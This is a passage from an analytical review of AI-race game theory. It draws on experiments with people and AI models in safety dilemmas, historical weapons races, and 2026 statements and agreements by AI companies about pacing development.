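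Monitoring could therefore be worse than none if it is good enough to tempt a country to wait for confirmation but too slow to make going first worthwhile. This applies only where trust is low. In this example, two firms that are sure of each other's rationality always benefit from faster news.

The assumption that stopping ends the danger also matters a great deal. If the technology stays dangerous after development ends, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm stops only when the growth of its profits, α, is no more than the rate at which the hazard is rising, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard itself. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is rising by 0.1 per unit of time. At a hazard of 0.1, this threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5, so a firm with α = 0.5 stops. At a hazard of 0.4, the threshold is only 0.2, and the same firm continues because it already faces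 such severe danger that it has little left to lose by adding to it.

### Warnings that tell rivals too much

A developer that is open about a danger may also reveal what its models can do, a risk it doesn't run by being open about stopping. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and restricted access to it while defenders fixed them. The announcement warned defenders, but it also told competitors what the model could do. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of trusted access for cybersecurity. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans.

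Ding models a lab that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. If it does, defenders reduce the danger. A rival can't tell from the warning how advanced the lab is, but it knows that advanced labs find such evidence more often. If the rival thinks the lab is probably advanced, it may speed up its own research to catch up, which makes an accident more likely.

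In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the labs that find such evidence are advanced. A rival that hears a warning gains by speeding up if it thinks the lab is more than 60% likely to be advanced. Advanced labs lose more than other labs when a rival chases them, so they stay silent more often. That lowers the share of warnings that come from advanced labs to exactly 60%, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not. It speeds up after 61% of warnings.

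The warnings still reduce the risk of an accident, though only by 0.024 percentage points. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too. Because it shares the danger, such a lab warns only when it expects the defenders' work to outweigh the rival's response. Outside rewards weaken this safeguard. Small ones help by drawing out warnings that labs would otherwise withhold, but with a large enough reward in the example, every warning makes the rival speed up and the risk rises by 0.077 percentage points.

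In the example, adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up from 61% to 8%, and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. A race may therefore need two kinds of disclosure. An inspector or a rival has to learn quickly when a firm speeds up or stops, while the details of a dangerous capability can go to the people who can fix the problem.

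### Why the shared danger doesn't cancel out

This seems to contradict Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the loss from a disaster cancels out and can't deter anyone. Tan says his model differs from the RAND game because the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

The same cancellation happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model under that assumption. Suppose two firms are level at the threshold and one of them will race forever. The other can't lower the frontier by slowing down, because its rival sets the frontier. The second firm therefore faces the hazard λ whatever it does. It gets 1/(2 + λ) by racing and 1/(3 + λ) by pacing, so racing is better however large λ is. For this reason, when firms can hide their progress for any length of time, joint racing from a level start is an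 equilibrium at every level of danger.

The two results therefore imply the same choice against a rival that is certain to race, but they differ on whether the rival is certain to race. If the rival slows down when it sees the firm slow down, the frontier is lower and so is the danger, which means the expected loss from disaster is no longer the same whether the firm races or slows down. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm's payoff is 0.4 if both firms pace and 0.345 if both race. A larger hazard lowers the payoff from racing but doesn't change the payoff from pacing.

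Tan's assumption is most plausible near the end of a race. Tan's game ends as soon as one side deploys, so the other side can't respond, and its threat to race in future no longer matters. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no such end. Their firms' profits grow smoothly, and a rival can always respond to a firm that pulls ahead. Their setup fits years of visible model releases better than it fits a final step that would give one side lasting dominance.

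In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, 1 − p is the chance that the race ends before a rival can reply, which connects the two cases. They keep this chance fixed, although it would presumably rise as AGI came closer. With a shared cost c of 1, the threat to race in response no longer deters cheating once the chance is above 62.5%. If both countries can foresee when that will happen, they expect to race from then on whatever they do earlier. Neither then has any later restraint to lose by racing in the round before, so both race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This doesn't happen if c is above 1.6, because restraint is then the best reply to restraint even in the last round, so both countries can hold back until the end.

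## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Models of AI races assume that players compare payoffs and act on the result. Researchers have studied what people and AI models do in games with similar payoffs. Each experiment with people includes only half of the problem. One has a prize for winning, and the others have a shared disaster.

### A race in which only the winner is in danger

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, the two players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move took a company forward one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. Players got 1 unit of the game's currency each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently,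 the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

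The loser faced no risk, however recklessly they had played. The experiment therefore tests how people race when winning is dangerous, not how they respond to a disaster that would harm both sides.

Suppose each player could only play Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout. The formulas in the paper then give these expected payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe alone | Game |
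|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

In the 60% game, a player should play Safe only if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will too, but in the 90% game it needs to be only 3% sure. Players who followed the payoffs should therefore have played Safe much more often in the 90% game.

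The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% (55.8% of the time) as when it was 90% (56.4%). Fernández Domingos and Han had planned this comparison in advance. They had also expected people's appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% version later, after noticing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Unsafe play in that version was higher, at 64.0%, and the difference was only just statistically significant in a simple comparison. But 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

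The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Part of this link may exist because some pairs played more recklessly throughout. In a second analysis that accounted for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, the link was less than half as strong and just missed statistical significance. People who opened with an Unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again later.

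The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was significant in an analysis that included the players' first moves (p = 0.048) but not in one that left them out (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play it again than those who were behind.

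In the models where firms pace themselves, pacing depends on each firm responding to the other. If people do tend to copy their rivals, both restraint and recklessness could spread from one firm to the other.

### Games with a shared loss

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game called the collective-risk dilemma, in which the whole group faces the same danger. Six people each received €40. In each of ten rounds, each person could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a fund for fighting climate change. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever money they had left. If it didn't, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

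Paying an equal share costs €20 and leaves €20. If nobody pays, each person can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. The group therefore gains from reaching the target only when the risk is 90%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reran the 90% version and added others in which people started with unequal sums. It reports that most of Milinski's groups missed the target. Even at 90%, only about half reached it.

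In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let people announce their plans before playing. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. In the basic version, the group had to buy 150 chips in total, or each member lost €15 from a separate fund of €20.

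Each student ended up with €32.50 if all ten bought 15 chips, and €16 if nobody bought any. A student who bought none while the other nine bought 15 each would cause the catastrophe and get €22.75. Buying 15 chips was therefore the best choice if everyone else did the same. But nobody could reach 150 chips alone, so buying nothing was also an equilibrium, which made the game a stag hunt with ten players.

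In other versions, the students didn't know exactly how large the loss would be, how many chips they needed, or both. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown amounts after they had chosen.

| Chips needed | Loss per person | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
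| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Each of the two failures in the first row happened because one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Cooperation did not suffer when students didn't know the size of the loss, but it collapsed when they didn't know the threshold.

The reason is that an uncertain threshold turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Once a group has 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to every member. Every chip also pays each member €0.05, so a €1 chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. The group does best by buying 200 chips, which leaves everyone with €30, but no selfish member would buy the €1 chips.

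Uncertainty about the threshold also made people's pledges less reliable. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When it was uncertain, the average group pledged more than 150 chips in total and bought about half that number. In a questionnaire afterwards, the students said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

### How much uncertainty people can stand

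*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a second experiment with 500 students, which varied the range in which the threshold could lie. If the range is w chips wide, one more chip within it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/w and is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer. A chip costs €1, so it is worth buying only if w is below about 15.8. Restraint should therefore survive a range of 10 chips but not 20.

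| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 |

In the second row, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a range of 20 chips, every group triggered the catastrophe. The change in outcomes came where the formula predicted, which is unusually good agreement for an experiment of this kind. The rates are rough, though, because each version had ten groups.

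The students in both experiments chose only once, and their uncertainty never changed. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied a more realistic case, in which people learn more as they go. They had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six, starting with $40 each. If a group's payments fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

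As before, large uncertainty undermined cooperation. Narrowing the range to between $108 and $132 led people to contribute more and lowered the probability of catastrophe, though not reliably. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 didn't have this effect. So late information may still help, but only if it is very precise. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold at all.

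### How far this applies to an AI race

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people could lose control of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can advance exactly as fast as safety allows because they know where the threshold is. The chip games suggest that developers who can't locate it will take too few precautions, even if they all agree that a disaster would be terrible.

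The results also suggest that disagreement about how bad a disaster would be matters less. But this finding is limited, because every student had good reason to avoid the catastrophe. The smallest loss a student could face was €10, and with a known threshold, any loss above €5.25 made buying one's share the best reply to others who bought theirs. Someone who thinks that AI may pose no serious danger might not have such a reason.

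Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a climate threshold is credible only if it comes from science, not politics. The known threshold deterred students because falling one chip short brought on a catastrophe. If AI developers agreed on their own limit, nothing would happen automatically to one that went slightly past it, so the other parties would have to impose a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest modeling climate treaties on the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

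The largest difference between these games and an AI race is that the games had no prize for the winner. A student who bought fewer chips saved a few euros but didn't win anything from the others. Suppose the organisers had added a prize for whoever bought the fewest chips, split in a tie. If the threshold was known and everyone else bought 15 chips, a student would do better to buy none as long as the prize was above about €11 and the organisers paid it even after a catastrophe.

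If the catastrophe also destroyed the prize, no prize would be large enough to justify buying none, because a student who did so would be certain to cause the catastrophe. But if the threshold were uncertain, a student could hold back chips, win the prize and still have a fair chance of keeping it. An AI race looks more like this last case, since a disaster would presumably ruin the winner's prize but nobody can say in advance which shortcut would cause it. The rate of cooperation in these games is therefore probably higher than we should expect in such a race.

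Other differences point in the opposite direction. The students in the chip games were strangers who moved once and could not respond to one another, whereas AI developers are few, know each other well and can react to each other's releases for years.

### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the race from Fernández Domingos and Han, who also co-wrote this paper. Each of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against copies of itself, and the researchers compared the models' moves with those of 340 people from the original experiment.

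Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4 nano, at 54%, came closest to the human average, but similar averages can come from different sequences of moves. The researchers sorted all the games into eleven groups by their sequence of moves. People's games appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three.

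The models also responded to risk in very different ways:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The figures for people leave out the first round. Claude Opus 5 distinguished most sharply between the risk levels, playing Unsafe on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%. This is close to optimal for a player facing a copy of itself, because two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones at 10% and far worse at 90%.

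A model can make sensible-looking moves without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and graded its 685 answers. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always gave the correct payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated that state after a move 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs 17% of the time.

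A model can therefore get the rules right and still lose track of the race, so researchers should run this kind of test before they describe a model's moves as a strategy. The seven larger or newer models didn't take the test, so we don't know whether they had the same trouble.

The models were also very sensitive to how the instructions described the executive in charge of the company. Describing the executive as having the strongest taste for risk instead of the weakest raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played. Simulations of an AI race that use AI models could therefore produce very different results depending on how the instructions describe the players.

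Races with three, four and five players used only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84%, 87% and 84%. We can't use these figures to test the prediction of Gan's model that labs will race harder when there are more of them, because the payoffs for each round changed with the number of players and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

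### AI models in safety dilemmas

GT-HarmBench, by Cobben and colleagues, covers more kinds of game, but each player moves only once. It contains 1,535 scenarios about dangers from AI, such as a defence minister's choice about autonomous weapons. Each scenario has the payoffs of one of six standard games. The researchers had fifteen models choose for both sides and counted how often the two choices gave the highest total payoff.

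That happened in 61% of cases overall. The rate was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas, 57% in stag hunts, 77% in chicken, and 100% in the games without a conflict. The results varied widely by model. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose restraint for both sides in 98% of stories and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

The low figure for stag hunts is discouraging, but it fits the experiments with people. About half of Milinski's groups failed in a game with the same basic structure, even when the risk was 90%.

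The models' choices also depended on how the question was put. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models chose the jointly best outcome about 11 percentage points less often on average. With the story removed and only the numbers left, the models made the selfish choice in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Their restraint in the full stories therefore seems to come largely from the description of what is at stake. A government that gave an AI adviser only a payoff table might get more aggressive advice than one that described the danger.

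Six of the models also played versions with outside help. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the rate of jointly best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In theory, a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma would race whatever the mediator recommended, but the models were probably following the advice.

In chicken, the share of games ending in a crash rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models that learned that the other side would give way often went straight ahead. This supports the worry that a promise of restraint can encourage a rival to race if the game is chicken.

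All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently. In most of the tests, each model played against itself, which makes coordination easier. When different models played each other, the rate of good outcomes was 6 points lower. Unlike the competitors in a real race, a model that chooses for a defence minister doesn't gain from victory or suffer in a disaster.

### A race with a prize and a shared disaster

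Some of these stories combine a decisive advantage for one side with a danger to both, but the AI model makes only a single choice, with nothing real at stake. None of the experiments with people described here combines a prize for the winner with a disaster for everyone.

Fernández Domingos and Han's race would need only two changes. The first is to give each player something to lose, say 100 units at the start, because a player who loses the original race has almost nothing for a disaster to take away. The second is to let a setback wipe out both players' money and not just the winner's. With a maximum risk of 60%, and players who are either Safe or Unsafe throughout, the expected payoffs would be:

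| Who loses from a setback | Both Safe | Unsafe alone | Both Unsafe | Safe alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 159 | 88.6 | 67.2 | 105.4 | Harmony |
| Both players | 159 | 88.6 | 67.2 | 42.2 | Stag hunt |

If a disaster would harm only the winner, a selfish player does best to stay Safe and let a reckless rival take the risk. If it would harm both players, staying Safe no longer protects a player from the rival's recklessness, so the best reply to an Unsafe rival is to race too. Selfish players should therefore race at least as much when the disaster is shared. People might instead race less if they care about ruining someone else, or if a common danger makes them trust each other more. An experiment comparing the two versions would show whether these motives outweigh the selfish incentive to race.

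## What past weapons programmes and today's racers show

Governments have raced to build weapons that could have ruined both winner and loser. These races had real stakes and, unlike the experiments, combined a prize for winning with a risk of shared disaster. The cases are few, and each differs from AI in important ways.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, while physicists in Berkeley were planning the atomic bomb, Edward Teller worried that its heat might set off nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air. If the reaction had sustained itself, it would have burned the atmosphere and killed everyone on both sides of the war. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Bethe soon decided it could not happen.

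Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was more alarmed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his view that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Someone who prefers certain defeat to a chance of disaster has an enmity far below 1.

The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. In the LessWrong post's formula, W/(W + |D|), a threshold of three in a million would mean that disaster is more than 300,000 times as bad as victory is good. But Bethe later denied that the project had accepted any such risk, because he considered the reaction impossible.

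Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the physics in August 1946, a year after the first test, though physicists had done similar calculations before the test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to very hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, but did not estimate a probability. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. Losses always exceeded gains, but the factor fell to about 1.6 at the worst point. Reaching such temperatures would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was then considering, and even then a further loss of energy would have stopped the reaction. The three physicists still asked for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

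Suppose there had been a real danger of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. A German bomb would have carried the same danger, so if the Germans were certain to build one, stopping the American project would only have left them to cause the disaster. The shared risk would therefore not have affected the decision whether to stop. The Americans' best move might have been to tell the Germans about the danger.

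German scientists may have had the same worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in *Inside the Third Reich* that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the prospect of ruling a burning planet. Speer was writing decades later and had reason to improve his reputation. He also gave a more ordinary reason for scaling back the German project, that a bomb would come too late for the war.

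Germany, the rival that had first justified the hurry, had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test in July 1945. The Americans went ahead because they were still at war with Japan and trusted the calculation that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. When the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, who helped to run the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

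The episode shows that people in a wartime race may look for a shared disaster and talk seriously about stopping. It can't show that they would have stopped, because their answer allowed them to continue. A small group of insiders also judged the risk in secret, and such judgements can be wrong. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), cites the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, whose designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. AI developers are in a worse position because they have no equation for calculating a safety factor.

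### Arms control that each side could check

American and Soviet leaders understood that a nuclear war would ruin both countries, but they kept building weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Two rivals can race to acquire a weapon that both dread using, particularly if each thinks its own arsenal prevents war.

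The superpowers found it easiest to limit activities that each could see the other doing. From November 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, although no treaty required it. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later. American instruments could detect a Soviet test, but nobody had detected the secret preparations, so the Soviet Union got a head start.

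Fallout from open-air nuclear tests harmed people everywhere, and such tests were easy to detect. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and nearly all the later tests were underground.

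Under the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited the number of missile silos and other things they could count by satellite, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They couldn't count the warheads inside a missile this way, and both went on to put several on a single missile.

Detection did help when one side broke the rules. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the violation until 1989, when they admitted it and agreed to take the radar down. The treaty survived in the meantime, partly because one radar could not decide a war. A rival that discovered a secret AI project might have less time to resolve the dispute.

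In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised not to seek military superiority, the prize in an arms race. Reagan had been saying the line about nuclear war since 1982, so repeating it revealed little about his views, though a joint statement was new. The promise about superiority was harder to believe, because Reagan was funding a space-based missile defence programme that Soviet leaders saw as an attempt to gain superiority. Reagan and Gorbachev's next summit, in 1986, broke down over that programme.

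More convincing evidence came with the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. In January 2022 the leaders of five nuclear-armed states, including Russia, repeated the Geneva sentence. But Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and Vladimir Putin put its nuclear forces on alert.

Arms control could let each side keep its arsenal because a country can own nuclear weapons without using them. If the danger of AI comes from building and running powerful systems, rivals have to restrain development itself. Nuclear test bans are then a closer precedent than limits on missiles, but they covered only tests that each side could observe.

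### A treaty that nobody could check

In November 1969 Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, saying that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The decision did not depend on what the Soviet Union did, so it resembles play in a harmony game. But the United States gave up little, since it already had nuclear weapons and Nixon's advisers doubted that germs would be much use in war. The leader in an AI race would probably have to give up much more.

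The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned developing or producing biological weapons but had no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. Outsiders had little chance of identifying the programme from a distance, because equipment that grows anthrax for weapons can also make vaccines. Britain and the United States learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989.

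Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so a leak mostly harms people near the laboratory. But the Soviet programme also produced smallpox, which is contagious. An escape could have caused an epidemic in any country, including the Soviet Union. The government accepted this risk in secret when its rival had already stopped its own programme.

In April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who wrote *Biohazard* (1999), the government moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan and expanded it. This fits Tan's prediction that a limited disaster would not slow a race, but it is an imperfect test because the cover-up kept the public from reacting and the victims were citizens of the country that was cheating.

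The cheating looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which a secret arsenal is worth having even if the rival has none, but it could also have happened in a stag hunt if Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were cheating. Alibek wrote that he had believed this until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. American intelligence may have encouraged the belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, described in 2000 how double agents gave Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing. How much those reports influenced the Soviet leadership remains unclear.

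Inspections could have helped in either game, by exposing the Soviet programme or by showing that the Americans had none. AI is harder to inspect than missiles but easier than germs. Large data centres are visible from space, but the same chips can serve customers, run safety tests or train a more dangerous model.

### Would you stop if the others did?

The heads of AI companies have described their preferences more openly than most Cold War leaders did. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. As Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said, "I would prefer that," and thought a pause would be better for the world, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

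Fudenberg and Koh infer that both companies are willing to slow down if the others do too. The table shows what a player would do in each of the five games.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Harmony | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers everyone pausing to everyone racing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pauses if rivals are certain to pause | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Races if rivals are certain to race | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

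If the answers were sincere, they are evidence against deadlock, but they don't settle whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Hassabis said he would advocate a pause, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, since it prefers everyone pausing to everyone racing. His answer would show that the game is a stag hunt only if he meant that Google DeepMind would stay paused even if it could restart unpunished while its rivals remained paused.

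Amodei's remark about enforcement is slight evidence that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because players in a stag hunt need only assurance that the others will stop. But people often use "enforceable" loosely to include verification. And what Amodei thinks is better for the world may not be what is best for Anthropic.

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders among the signers. The signers wanted the means to slow down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or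 a pause.

Reports of the number of signers differ because people kept adding their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from the first day, which has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The count had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and the software developer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names, so some employees probably thought signing was risky. That makes the letter slightly better evidence than a remark on a conference stage, but only about employees, who don't set their companies' pace.

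Two days after the letter came out, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that progress may soon require a slowdown but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. This doesn't establish that the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that refuses to slow down alone could also be in a stag hunt or a deadlock.

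### Calls for limits, and who gains from them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in September and called for companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. The fear of a reckless race and the fear of stopping alone are the two fears in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support.

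In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that governments require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and have the power to block risky training. A lab with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain, according to the December Axios report *AI leaders beg*.

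Sacks's charge is hard to dismiss in theory, because rivals can want to slow down together without fearing any disaster. The RAND example with no shared danger shows this if racing costs each racer 1 in extra computing power. Two firms that both hold back then get 6 each, and two that both race get 5 each. A firm that races alone gets 6.6 and leaves its rival with 4.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms would welcome a rule that slowed them both down. AI companies spend enormous sums on computing power, so they have a plausible financial reason to want such a rule.

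The details of a company's proposal are better evidence of its motive than the fact that it made one. Risk assessments and outside tests cost small companies a larger share of their income than large ones, so established firms may gain from them. The waiting period, by contrast, would apply to whichever lab had just built the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic. But it would also apply to close rivals when they caught up, and might make it harder for them to overtake. Self-interest and fear of disaster could each lead a firm to make this proposal, and the same person may have both motives.

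In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to agree on a framework for pacing themselves. A lab willing to stop if its rivals did could have tried this before turning to the federal government. But labs have at least one innocent reason to go to the government instead, since an agreement between competitors to slow their products might break antitrust law.

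A company's spending and the documents it signs should count for more than its public statements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue a company for hiding a serious risk, so the warning is more than publicity. But the same legal pressure leads companies to list remote dangers, and the warning gives no probability. OpenAI delayed its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A company that fears a disaster but expects its rivals to race would raise money in the same way as one that isn't worried.

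### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had that day ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", so the title covers AI in general. In the one-page document, the companies promise four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists oversight by the companies' boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

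Leaders at four of the six signatories had backed Amodei's call to slow down, yet they signed an agreement that doesn't limit their pace. Their earlier statements may still have been sincere. The Accord was Trump's project, and that morning he had promised not to "stifle" the technology. Nvidia, which sells chips to the other signatories, also has little reason to want them to buy fewer. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

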